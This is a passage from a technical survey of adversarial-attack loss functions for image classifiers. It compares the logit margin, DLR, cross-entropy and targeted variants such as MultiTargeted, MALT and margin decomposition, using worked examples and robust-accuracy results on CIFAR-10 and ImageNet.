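Class j can overtake class i only if it gains more, which requires j to have the larger sum. Each new runner-up therefore has a larger sum than the last, and the attack never returns to a class it has left. Climbing alone does not cause repeated switching, but it remains possible because real networks are not linear and the budget does restrict pixels.

Training a robust model, by contrast, lowers the largest wrong-class logit, which the attack raises. Suppose two wrong classes have logits of 4.01 and 4, and each training step lowers the larger by 0.1. The logits become (3.91, 4), then (3.91, 3.90), then (3.81, 3.90). The leading wrong class changes at every step, and the gradient changes with it.

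Ding and colleagues found the gradients unstable when they tried the logit margin in max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which moves the decision boundary away from the training images. They attribute the instability to the piecewise form of the loss, whose gradient can fluctuate widely where two pieces meet. The loss also ignores most of the logits, which they considered a second flaw, so they replaced the maximum with a log-sum-exp, which gives the soft margin.

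With the soft margin, the gradient in the first example shifts gradually between the two wrong classes. Class 2's share of the wrong-class gradient falls from 0.501 to 0.496, while class 3's rises from 0.496 to 0.501. Ding and colleagues then used cross-entropy to update the network, because the gradient of cross-entropy is a positive multiple of the soft margin's.

A multiplier T can make the smoothed maximum sharper:

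```
smoothed maximum = (1 / T) · log(sum of exp(T · z_i) over i ≠ y)
```

The smoothed maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most log(K - 1)/T, so raising T from 1 to 10 reduces the largest possible gap to a tenth. A larger T makes the smoothed maximum follow the runner-up more closely but also makes the transition between runners-up more abrupt. In exact arithmetic, PGD on cross-entropy with all the logits multiplied by T takes the same steps as PGD on this smoothed margin.

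The soft margin can be positive even when the classifier is right, so it cannot replace the logit margin as a test of whether an attack has succeeded. For the logits (3, 2, 2, 2), where the first class is the true one, the soft margin is 0.10 and the logit margin is -1. MMA training runs PGD and then uses bisection to find where the soft margin crosses zero along the direction that PGD found. The error is on the cautious side there, since the shortest distance to a zero of the soft margin is a lower bound on the distance to the true boundary, as Ding and colleagues show. But an attack that stopped where the soft margin crosses zero could report adversarial examples that the model still classifies correctly.

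Smoothing is less clearly useful in an attack. As with splitting the gradient, if two nearly tied classes need opposite changes to a pixel, their contributions cancel out. Smoothing also spreads the gradient over wrong classes that may never take first place. On the TRADES model discussed earlier, PGD was stronger with the logit margin than with cross-entropy.

Brief smoothing at the start might still help. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tracked which class ranked tenth during an attack and found that it settled after a few steps. This is only indirect evidence about the runner-up, which ranks far above tenth. In a simpler variant of the attack, they computed the initial gradient with cross-entropy and used DLR after that. This gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR alone on all 12 models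 they tested, by 0.18 to 1.10 percentage points. The opposite order, DLR followed by cross-entropy, was weaker than cross-entropy followed by DLR on all eight models where they tried it.

These results are consistent with smoothing helping while the runner-up class is still changing. But cross-entropy also avoids DLR's denominator, which can itself cause problems when the wrong classes have similar logits. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

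An attack that combines the losses in this way also has to reset APGD's record of the best loss value. Cross-entropy is never negative, and DLR is never positive while the classifier is right, so a stored cross-entropy value would exceed every DLR value before the first success. Until then, APGD would return to its starting image whenever it halved the step.

### Ties in DLR's denominator

DLR's denominator contains the third-largest logit, so a tie for second place affects more than the choice of runner-up. With the logits (5, 0, 0, 0), DLR is -5/5 = -1, its minimum for a correctly classified input. If the code takes class 2 as the runner-up and class 3 as the third class, the gradients are:

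```
logit margin:  (-1, 1,    0,   0)
DLR:           ( 0, 0.2, -0.2, 0)
```

The true class's component of the DLR gradient is zero, so the attack uses the whole step to separate the runner-up from the third class. It brightens the earlier pixel, even though this increases the true class's lead by raising its logit at a rate of 3 and the runner-up's at a rate of 1.

The tie breaks after one step, but its effect lasts longer. At logits (5, 0.1, -0.1, 0), the true class's gradient component is -0.004 and the runner-up's is 0.2, so the true class has only 2% of the runner-up's weight. The attack still brightens the pixel, and starts to darken it only when the runner-up has covered a third of the distance from the third class's logit to the true class's. An attack with many steps can recover, but one with few steps may use most of them on the wrong pixels.

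Targeted DLR has the same problem at (5, 0, 0, 0), where its value is -1 for every target and the true class's gradient component is zero.

When the true class is in a three-way tie for first place, as in (4, 4, 4, -1), the margin and DLR's denominator are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Torchattacks, a library whose APGD code links to the AutoAttack repository, avoids this by adding 10^-12 to the denominator. The loss is then 0, and its gradient has two nonzero components, -10^12 and 10^12. Sign steps and L2-normalised steps both remove this scale, but an attack that moved by a fixed multiple of the raw gradient would move straight to the edge of the budget.

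The safeguard works in single precision but fails in half precision, where 10^-12 rounds to zero and the calculation is 0/0 again. Torchattacks adds the same constant in its targeted version, where the denominator is zero only when the four largest logits are equal.

If all three tied classes are wrong, as in (0, 4, 4, 4) with the true class listed first, the margin is 4 and DLR becomes 4 × 10^12. This image already counts as an error, so the robust accuracy doesn't change, but the value would dominate any average of the loss over a batch.

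MIFPE, the rescaled cross-entropy described earlier, divides by the gap between the two largest logits, so a tie between just those two, as at (5, 5, 1, -1), makes it undefined. An implementation therefore needs a safeguard in the denominator too, especially in half precision.

### After the true class has lost first place

The four logit values in the next table are the same as in the running example, but the true class now has the second, third or fourth largest. Each list starts with the true class's logit.

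| Rank of true class | Logits | Logit margin | Margin clamped at κ = 0 | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4, 6, 1, -1) | 2 | 0 | 2.13 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1, 6, 4, -1) | 5 | 0 | 5.13 | 1 |
| 4 | (-1, 6, 4, 1) | 7 | 0 | 7.13 | 1.4 |

The unclamped logit margin keeps growing, and its gradient is (-1, 1, 0, 0) in all three rows. The clamped margin is flat, so the attack stops. Cross-entropy no longer saturates. The true class's component of its gradient, p_y - 1, is -0.882 at rank two, -0.994 at rank three and -0.999 at rank four.

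DLR's gradient depends on the true class's rank:

```
rank 2:  (-0.20,  0.12, 0.08, 0)
rank 3:  ( 0,     0,    0,    0)
rank 4:  (-0.20, -0.08, 0,    0.28)
```

When the true class ranks third, the numerator and denominator of DLR both equal the largest logit minus the true class's logit. DLR is then exactly 1 whatever the logits are, and its gradient is zero. Croce and Hein write that maximising DLR after a misclassification lowers the true class's score compared with the other classes, which holds at rank two but not at rank three.

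When the true class ranks fourth, the gradient is nonzero, but following it lowers the leading wrong class's logit. Reducing that logit from 6 to 5 cuts the wrong class's lead over the true class from 7 to 6, yet raises DLR from 1.4 to 1.5 because the denominator shrinks proportionally more than the numerator. DLR is therefore a poor measure of how confidently the model has misclassified an image.

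This plateau cannot prevent the first success in a fixed-budget attack, because the classifier is already wrong whenever the true class ranks third. After that success, the plateau is harmless if the code records every misclassified image. Torchattacks saves these images as the attack proceeds, separately from the image with the highest loss, and keeps an input marked as broken even if a later step restores the correct prediction.

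APGD keeps moving briefly after it reaches the plateau, where the gradient is zero. Its momentum term repeats a quarter of the previous move, so the image moves by a quarter of the last step, then a sixteenth, and so on, drifting by at most a third of that step in total. If the code checks only the final image, this drift could in principle undo a success near the boundary.

The plateau matters more when an attacker wants a confident error, for example to transfer it to another model. An untargeted DLR attack can stall as soon as the true class falls to third place, even if the top wrong class barely leads the second. In a three-class problem, third place is last, so the attack can make no further progress with DLR from there.

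### Inputs misclassified before the attack

An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error in robust accuracy, because a perturbation of zero is within any budget. The safest procedure is to record these images as errors and attack only the rest. Torchattacks does this by default, and with several restarts it attacks only the images on which no earlier attempt has succeeded.

If an evaluator attacks every image and checks only the final result, the measured robust accuracy can be slightly too high. Noise from the random start may correct the prediction on a misclassified image near the decision boundary, and if the attack then fails to make the prediction wrong again, the image is counted as robust. Counting every image that was misclassified before the attack as an error prevents this.

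Torchattacks also has an option that returns the image with the highest loss instead of a misclassified one. With this option, it attacks the whole batch, including images that the model misclassified before the attack. Some of those images may have the true class in third place, where DLR has no gradient and the search depends on random starts. Cross-entropy or the unclamped logit margin would keep changing those images.

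MMA training also has to treat misclassified images separately. Their distance to an error is already zero, and Ding and colleagues note that the gradient of this distance with respect to the network's weights is zero as well. Since a zero gradient can't guide weight updates, they apply ordinary cross-entropy to the unperturbed image. For correctly classified images, they apply cross-entropy at the estimated nearest error, and only if that error is closer than a chosen maximum distance.

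The final table lists the gradient of each loss in these cases, with the true class's logit first. "Pushes both" means the loss lowers the true class's logit and raises the logit of at least one leading wrong class.

| Case | Logits | Logit margin | Margin clamped at κ = 0 | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class tied for first | (5, 5, 1, -1) | Pushes both | Zero, half or full, depending on the code | Pushes both | Pushes both |
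| Two wrong classes tied for second | (6, 4, 4, -1) | Pushes both; one wrong class or a split | Same as unclamped | Pushes both; shared between the tied classes | No push on true class |
| Three-way tie for first | (4, 4, 4, -1) | Pushes both; one wrong class or a split | Zero, half or full, depending on the code | Pushes both; shared between the tied classes | Undefined without a safeguard |
| True class second | (4, 6, 1, -1) | Pushes both | Zero | Pushes both | Pushes both |
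| True class third | (1, 6, 4, -1) | Pushes both | Zero | Pushes both | Zero |
| True class fourth | (-1, 6, 4, 1) | Pushes both | Zero | Pushes both | Lowers true class and leading wrong class |

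## Choosing which wrong class to push towards

An untargeted margin loss always pushes towards the wrong class that currently has the highest logit, but a wrong class with a lower logit may need a smaller change to the image. An attack can therefore use all its steps pushing towards a class it cannot reach, even though it could reach another class within the perturbation budget.

### The distance to each boundary

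Each wrong class i shares a boundary with the true class, where their logits are equal. Let h_i be the gradient of z_i - z_y with respect to the image. If the logits were linear in the image, the distances to that boundary would be:

```
L2 distance = (z_y - z_i) / (Euclidean length of h_i)
L∞ distance = (z_y - z_i) / (sum of |h_i| over the pixels)
```

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) derives the L2 version for linear classifiers. It compares the logit gap to a distance and the gradient's size to a speed, so their ratio is like a travel time. For a real network, the formulas are first-order estimates that hold near the current image.

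Suppose the true class has a logit of 6 and there are two wrong classes, A and B:

| Wrong class | Logit | Gap to true class | Gradient norm | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Class A is the runner-up, but class B's boundary is only half as far away because its gap closes three times as fast.

The gradient norm used to estimate the distance to each wrong class has to match the attack's budget. For example, suppose one wrong class has a gap of 3 and the gradient (3, 0, 0, 0), and another has a gap of 4 and the gradient (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The L2 distance is the gap divided by the gradient's Euclidean length, which is 3 for both classes, so the first class is nearer, at 1 against 1.33. The L∞ distance is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is 3 for the first class and 6 for the second, so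 the second class is nearer, at 0.67 against 1.

An older attack, *DeepFool* (2015), uses this estimate at every step. It replaces each boundary with a linear approximation at the current image and moves the image to the nearest one. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, it then enlarges the final perturbation slightly, for example by 2%, to make sure the image crosses the real boundary. The original method measures L2 distance, but *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the DeepFool paper also adapts it to other norms. The untargeted version of FAB also linearises the boundaries. Both attacks need a gradient for every class they consider at every step, which takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of classes.

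### How the untargeted margin misses a nearer class

Classes A and B can show the failure in one dimension. Let δ be the change to a single pixel, and suppose that A gains on the true class as δ rises, while B gains as δ falls. The untargeted margin is then

```
margin = max(-2 + δ, -3 - 3δ)
```

With a budget of 1.5, the attack can succeed only by moving left, where B overtakes the true class at δ = -1. But A is the runner-up at the original image, so the gradient points right. The attack ends at δ = 1.5 with a margin of -0.5, and the classifier is still correct.

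A random start helps only if it falls below δ = -0.25, where B becomes the runner-up. This happens 42% of the time, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 66% of the time. Targeting A in one run and B in another always succeeds.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) use a similar example in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* to motivate an attack called MultiTargeted. In their example, two random starts succeed 75% of the time, and in a more extreme version only 25%. They also generated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Among the inputs that had an adversarial example, PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16%. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, it succeeded on 92.39%. As a classifier becomes more robust, fewer wrong classes are reachable, so this weakness matters more for the models that evaluators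 most want to test.

Random starts may help even less on images than in one dimension. Suppose that each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image affects a logit difference at the same rate, some upwards and some downwards. Uniform random noise within the budget then typically changes the difference by about 1% as much as the best perturbation could, because most of the random changes cancel out. Such a start rarely changes the runner-up unless two wrong classes already have similar logits.

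### Two targeted margins

Aiming at each wrong class separately requires a targeted loss. Two different losses go by the name of targeted margin:

```
target against true class:  z_t - z_y
target against best rival:  z_t - (largest z_i among i ≠ t)
```

MultiTargeted uses the first, which also forms the numerator of targeted DLR. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack uses the second with its sign reversed. The table compares both with the untargeted margin for three classes.

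| Logits (true, target, third) | Predicted class | Target against true | Target against best rival | Untargeted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 4) | True | -2 | -2 | -1 |
| (4, 3, 5) | Third | -1 | -2 | 1 |
| (3, 4, 5) | Third | 1 | -1 | 2 |

In the second row, both targeted margins are negative although the input is already misclassified. Code that counts a success only when the targeted loss becomes positive would miss this error. An evaluator who measures robust accuracy must therefore check the predicted class and count any misclassification as a success.

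Maximizing the best-rival margin could even undo the error. Its gradient at (4, 3, 5) is (0, 1, -1), so a step along it lowers the logit of the third class, which caused the misclassification. If the logits move to (4, 3.5, 3.5), this margin improves from -2 to -0.5, but the classifier is correct again.

The third row shows the opposite problem. The target-against-true margin is positive, but an attacker who needs that particular wrong class has not succeeded, because the model predicts another wrong class. The margin's gradient no longer compares the target with the class the model predicts.

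While the classifier is right, the true class scores highest among the classes other than the target, so the two losses are identical. The choice between them doesn't affect an evaluation that accepts any error and stops at the first one, but it matters when the attacker needs a specific class.

### When rivals take turns

The best-rival margin lowers only one competing logit at a time, so another can take the lead at the next step. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) shows a CIFAR-10 image on which this happened during an APGD attack towards class 7. Classes 8 and 9 alternated as the top class, and class 7 never overtook both.

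Lin and colleagues then examined 512 images on each of two defended models. They counted the images for which, at some budget, the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times. They found 226 on a model by Ding and colleagues and 265 on a model by Wong and colleagues. Switching is therefore common, but it may not have caused every failure.

Their minimal-difference (MD) loss pushes down every class that is ahead of the target:

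```
MD = sum over all classes i of max(z_i + 10^-15 - z_t, 0)
```

The attacker minimises this loss, which adds up how far each competing logit exceeds the target's. Classes below the target contribute nothing. At the logits (4, 3, 5), with the target second, the loss is 1 + 2 = 3, ignoring the tiny constant. The attacker reduces it by moving the logits along (-1, 2, -1), which raises the target and lowers both competitors. The best-rival margin ignores the true class here because another class has a higher logit.

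The constant is meant to keep a class in the sum when it ties with the target. Lin and colleagues chose it for Python's double-precision numbers. In single (32-bit) precision, adding 10^-15 to a logit of 1 leaves it unchanged, so a tied class may have no gradient. A single-precision implementation therefore needs a larger constant.

On seven defended CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 16/255, APGD found 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial examples, in relative terms, with the MD loss than with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the best-rival margin. Across all the models and datasets tested, including ImageNet, Lin and colleagues report average gains of 0.5% to 12.3% over the other losses. Every attack ran for 100 steps and took nearly the same time, so extra computation does not explain the gains.

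On the model by Ding and colleagues, out of 10,000 attempts, the MD loss succeeded on an average of 363 images that the best-rival margin missed, and the best-rival margin succeeded on 86 that the MD loss missed. DLR found the fewest adversarial examples on this model, perhaps partly because its numerator compares the target only with the true class.

Lin and colleagues got further gains from a new optimiser, which lets the image temporarily exceed the perturbation budget, with a penalty. They tuned its settings for each defence, so the comparison between losses under APGD is better evidence for the MD loss itself.

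All these results concern attacks that must reach a chosen class. For untargeted attacks, Lin and colleagues return to a clamped logit margin. When any wrong class counts as success, lowering the score of every class ahead of the target is counterproductive, because one of those classes might have been the easiest to reach.

### MultiTargeted

MultiTargeted runs PGD at least once towards each wrong class. To save time, it can target only the T wrong classes with the highest logits. The total number of PGD steps is the number of steps per run, times the number of starts per target, times the number of targets.

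Gowal and colleagues prove that on a linear classifier with K classes and a convex budget, K - 1 runs, one per wrong class, always find the best perturbation. Each targeted loss is linear, so any local maximum within the budget is also a global one. The untargeted margin is the largest of several linear functions, so it can have several local maxima, as in the one-dimensional example. The same guarantee holds for a network that is linear throughout the budget, but not for networks in general.

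The table compares robust accuracy under MultiTargeted and untargeted PGD at equal numbers of gradient evaluations. Each attack ran for up to 180,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST, stopping early if it succeeded.

| Model | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

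The comparison slightly favours untargeted PGD, because Gowal and colleagues tuned its optimiser, step size and loss for each model but used fixed settings for MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted was still stronger on both CIFAR-10 models. In a separate test on four CIFAR-10 models, targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes clearly beat untargeted PGD on all but the Mądry model. Giving untargeted PGD more restarts barely helped, as one would expect if random starts seldom change the class it pushes towards.

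Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal on MNIST to the model's non-linearity. They collected gradients at random points within the budget and found that these varied in more directions on this model than on a smaller MNIST model, where MultiTargeted did better. When the loss has many local maxima even for a single target, dividing the restarts among nine targets leaves too few for each.

The choice of loss also changed how two defences compared. Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet models by Xie and colleagues at a budget of 16/255. One model had extra layers meant to remove noise from the network's internal features. It looked more robust than the other under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

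### The Minimum-Margin Attack

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, combine the same targeted loss with APGD's automatic step sizes. Their attack works as follows:

1. Rank the wrong classes by their probability on the original image.
2. Run the attack towards the highest-ranked class.
3. Stop if the classifier makes any error. Otherwise, move on to the next class.
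4. Give up after a fixed number of targets.

The fastest version, MM3, tries three targets with 20 steps each, so it needs at most 60 steps per image. MM+ tries nine targets with 100 steps each. The number of targets does not depend on the number of classes, which matters most on datasets with many classes, such as CIFAR-100.

Gao and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when it targets only some of the wrong classes. The table compares attacks that try three or five target classes with attacks that try every wrong class. SVHN is a ten-class dataset of photographed house numbers.

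| Dataset | Successes kept, 3 targets | Time, 3 targets | Successes kept, 5 targets | Time, 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.13% | 33.58% | 99.78% | 55.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.49% | 3.11% | 99.82% | 5.07% |
| SVHN | 98.78% | 33.33% | 99.67% | 55.49% |

Three targets are enough for a quick check during training, but the difference from using more targets matters more for a published robust accuracy. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, MM3 left an accuracy of 46.69% with three targets, compared with 46.21% for nine. A gap of about half a point can change which of two defences ranks higher.

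MM+ reduced accuracy on that model to 46.12%, the same as a version of AutoAttack with targeted DLR and targeted FAB. Gao and colleagues' headline claim that MM3 takes 3% of AutoAttack's time is based on a version with untargeted DLR and FAB, which reduced accuracy to 46.43%. Croce and Hein's standard AutoAttack is closer to the targeted version, and MM3 takes about 2% of the targeted version's time.

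Across four datasets, 20-step PGD succeeded 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points more often with the targeted margin than with the untargeted margin. But trying several targets takes several 20-step runs, so part of this gain may come from the extra steps.

Comparing targeted losses with each other avoids that problem. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the plain targeted margin succeeded on 5,219 and targeted DLR on 5,078. The plain margin succeeded on all but two of the images where DLR did, and on 143 others. This fits the earlier finding that targeted DLR can initially raise the true class's logit when the target class ranks low, which wastes some of the attack's 20 steps.

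### Ranking targets by distance

MultiTargeted with restricted targets and the Minimum-Margin Attack choose the classes with the highest outputs, so they can miss a class whose logit is low but whose decision boundary is close. MALT, the method of Melamed and colleagues, ranks classes by their estimated distance to the decision boundary. To estimate these distances, it takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, computes one gradient for each, and divides each class's logit gap to the true class by the norm of the corresponding gradient difference. It then runs APGD with targeted DLR towards the nine nearest classes, stopping at the first success.

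The score as printed subtracts the true class's logit from the target's, so every score is negative on a correctly classified image. Under the lemma behind it, the target is the class with the smallest score, which, taken literally, is the most distant class, so an implementation should start with the scores closest to zero. The lemma is about L2 distance, but the experiments use L∞ budgets, for which the matching divisor would be the sum of absolute gradient values.

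On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack had failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits, respectively. Such cases are rare. Across nine defended CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, robust accuracy was between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack. The largest difference on ImageNet, 0.06 points, is three of 5,000 images. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT also succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did.

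The more practical result is the time saved. The table gives the worst-case number of forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute gradients.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALT | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| AutoAttack | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

The ranking adds only 100 backward passes. Almost all the saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other three attacks. One of them, Square Attack, uses 5,000 forward passes and no gradients. An evaluator who drops these attacks is more likely to overestimate the robustness of models whose gradients mislead every version of APGD. All nine models in the test came from the top of RobustBench, so the results give little evidence about that risk.

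Ranking the classes once at the start is enough only if the gradients stay similar as the attack changes the image. Melamed and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. On real defended models, they found that gradients changed little along random directions and more along adversarial ones. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 gave the same robust accuracy, 59.84%, on the one model where they tried it.

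On a ten-class dataset, nine targets include every wrong class, so ranking them can only make an attack succeed sooner.

### Targeted against untargeted DLR

Croce and Hein tested both forms of DLR before choosing the targeted one for AutoAttack. Targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of the 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models in their comparison, with a median difference of about 2.5 percentage points. The exception was Xiao and colleagues' model, whose discontinuous outputs make gradients unreliable.

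Untargeted DLR had 500 steps per image (five random restarts of 100 steps), while targeted DLR had 900 (100 steps for each of nine targets). The two losses also have different denominators, so the test does not isolate the effect of the choice of target.

Croce and Hein ran the same comparison with FAB, which helps to interpret the largest differences. The figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

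| Model | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted | FAB, untargeted | FAB, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Wang | 48.41% | 35.93% | 38.88% | 35.41% |
| Zhang and Xu | 49.40% | 37.54% | 40.36% | 38.99% |
| Zhang and Wang | 48.96% | 37.29% | 40.84% | 38.48% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50.26% | 41.74% | 47.18% | 42.47% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 46.03% | 44.28% | 45.41% | 44.75% |
| TRADES | 54.04% | 53.10% | 53.79% | 53.45% |

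On the first three models, untargeted FAB was 8 to 10 points stronger than untargeted DLR. Much of the 12-point improvement from targeted DLR therefore reflects a weakness of untargeted DLR on these models, which an attack can avoid without fixing a target class. FAB may have done better because it considers every linearised boundary, but it also differs from APGD in its optimiser and objective.

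The extra 400 steps are unlikely to explain a 12-point difference, since additional restarts did little to help untargeted PGD in Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. The extra steps could explain more of the small differences at the bottom of the table. When Gowal and colleagues used equal budgets and a plain logit margin, targeting had an advantage of only about half a point on the Mądry and TRADES models.

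On MNIST, targeted DLR was weaker than untargeted DLR on six of nine models, by up to 1.41 points, and stronger on two. Both reduced the ninth model's accuracy to 0%. The unequal budgets cannot explain this result, because untargeted DLR had fewer steps. Targeted DLR had only one start per target, which fits Gowal and colleagues' explanation that restarts matter more on highly non-linear MNIST models. Croce and Hein kept the targeted form anyway, because Square Attack was stronger than either DLR attack on nearly all of these models.

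## When one half of the margin overpowers the other

An attack can follow a large, accurate gradient towards a reachable class and still move away from the error. The logit margin is the difference between two logits, so its gradient with respect to the image is the sum of two halves:

```
gradient of margin = gradient of (runner-up's logit) + gradient of (-true class's logit)
```

When the gradients of the margin's two halves point in different directions and one is much larger, the larger one sets the direction of the sign step at most pixels, even if the smaller one points to an adversarial example. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect, and the published version, *Imbalanced gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), adds more defences and some useful controls. The affected defences include the three on which untargeted DLR was 8 to 10 points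 weaker than untargeted FAB.

### A one-dimensional example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sketch of two logits that depend on a single input value x. The functions below behave like the ones in the sketch. The original input is x = 0, and the attacker may change x by up to 2 in either direction.

```
true class:   T(x) = min(7, 6 - 2x)
wrong class:  R(x) = max(3 - x, 2 - 3x)
```

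| x | -2 | -1 | -0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Margin, R - T | 1 | -2 | -3.5 | -3 | -2 | -1 |

At x = 0, the wrong class's logit R has slope -1 and the negated true-class logit -T has slope 2, so the margin R - T has slope 1. PGD on the margin therefore moves right and ends at x = 2, where the classifier is still correct. The adversarial examples are on the left, below x = -1.67. Both logits rise in that direction, but T stops at 7 while R continues to 8. An attack that maximizes R alone moves left and reaches them.

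Choosing another target class cannot help, because there is only one wrong class. A random start works if it falls below -0.5, which happens 37.5% of the time.

Splitting the margin into halves also has a weakness, because which half dominates depends partly on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on classification. For example, adding 2x to both logits changes neither the predictions nor the margin, but the slope of R at x = 0 becomes 1, so an attack on R alone now moves right and fails. Probabilities do not have this ambiguity, and a later attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) defines the margin on them instead.

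### The gradient imbalance ratio

An image has thousands of colour values, and the two halves may agree at some and conflict at others. Ma and colleagues summarise the conflict with the gradient imbalance ratio, which they calculate as follows:

1. For each colour value, find the slope of the runner-up's logit, a, and the slope of minus the true class's logit, b.
2. Keep only the values where a and b have opposite signs.
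3. Divide these into two groups, according to whether a or b is larger in absolute size.
4. In each group, add up the absolute values of a + b.
5. Divide the larger total by the smaller.

Here is the calculation for an image with four values:

| Value | a | b | a + b | Larger half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | 3 | 2 | True class |
| 2 | 1 | -5 | -4 | True class |
| 3 | 2 | -1 | 1 | Runner-up |
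| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Left out, since the halves agree |

The totals are 6 for the true class and 1 for the runner-up, so the ratio is 6. Adding a thousand more values like the fourth to the image would leave the ratio at 6, although the halves would then agree almost everywhere. A high ratio therefore does not mean that the conflict affects much of the image. The ratio is infinite or undefined if one group is empty, as it always is with a single input value.

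Ma and colleagues average the ratio over 1,000 test images for each model. They warn that the ratio cannot predict how far an attack overestimates robustness. For example, MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently, has a higher ratio than sensible training and JARN-AT1, two of the defences in the results below. Yet the attack designed to exploit the imbalance beat the best other attack by only 0.30 points on MART, compared with 2.33 points on sensible training and 2.04 on JARN-AT1.

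One reason is that the ratio describes only the starting image. On five images from one of the affected models, the ratio fell within a few PGD steps whether the attack used the whole margin or either half alone, but only the runner-up's half brought it steadily towards 1.

### Attacking one half at a time

Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on five defended CIFAR-10 models with four losses: cross-entropy, the full margin and each half of the margin. On a model with standard adversarial training, each half was weaker than the full margin. On the other four, raising the runner-up's logit alone found more adversarial examples than the full margin did. The optimiser and step size were the same for every loss, so this is good evidence that the true class's half was misleading the attack. (The comparison can also serve as a diagnostic test.)

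Cross-entropy performed almost the same as the true class's half of the margin on these four models. A likely reason is that cross-entropy spreads its upward push over nine wrong classes, whose gradients can partly cancel, while its push against the true class keeps its full weight.

The margin decomposition (MD) attack starts with one half and then switches to the full margin:

```
for restart r = 1, 2, ..., n:
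    start from the original image plus random noise
    for step k = 1 to K:
        if k < K':
            loss = runner-up's logit          (r even)
                   -(true class's logit)      (r odd)
            α    = ε · (1 + cos(π · (k - 1) / K'))
        else:
            loss = runner-up's logit - true class's logit
            α    = ε · (1 + cos(π · (k - K') / (K - K')))
        take a sign step of size α, then project
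        keep the image if its loss is the highest so far
```

The default is 100 steps, with the switch at step 20. The last line should compare images by their full margin in both stages. Otherwise, a first-stage image whose runner-up has a logit of 4 would rank above every second-stage image with a margin below 4.

The order of the restarts also matters. As printed, the rule starts with the true class's half, which is the misleading one on the four affected models. An evaluator who runs the attack only once would therefore not start with the runner-up's half, unless the code counts restarts from zero.

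In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks towards zero. A step of 2ε is wide enough to cross the whole range the budget allows, so after projection every colour value with a nonzero gradient is at an edge of that range, wherever it was before. The first stage's image therefore affects the second stage almost only through the direction of the margin's gradient at that image.

### Results on defended models

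In an earlier version of the study, MD reduced robust accuracy by more than 2 points compared with the best single baseline attack for 6 of 17 defences. In the published version, the drop exceeded 1 point for 11 of 24 defences. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the six defences that lost more than 2 points, and for standard adversarial training. Output diversified initialisation (ODI) uses its first two steps to push the logits in a random direction.

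| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | ODI | APGD, DLR | FAB | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 52.87% | 43.96% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 51.82% | 43.78% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 44.73% | 46.36% | 43.79% | 39.39% |
| Sensible training | 60.61% | 46.32% | 50.54% | 42.24% | 39.91% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 19.73% | 20.57% | 20.14% | 17.32% |
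| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 47.23% | 46.85% | 45.94% | 44.70% |

The earlier version did not include FAB as a baseline. With FAB added, only bilateral training, sensible training and JARN-AT1 still lose more than 2 points, and FAB beats MD on adversarial interpolation. However, FAB is slower.

The sixth defence is the MMA model by Ding and colleagues, for which the earlier version of the paper reports a drop of 2.57 points and the published version reports 1.96. The published figure is doubtful because most of its row in the table repeats the row for another defence.

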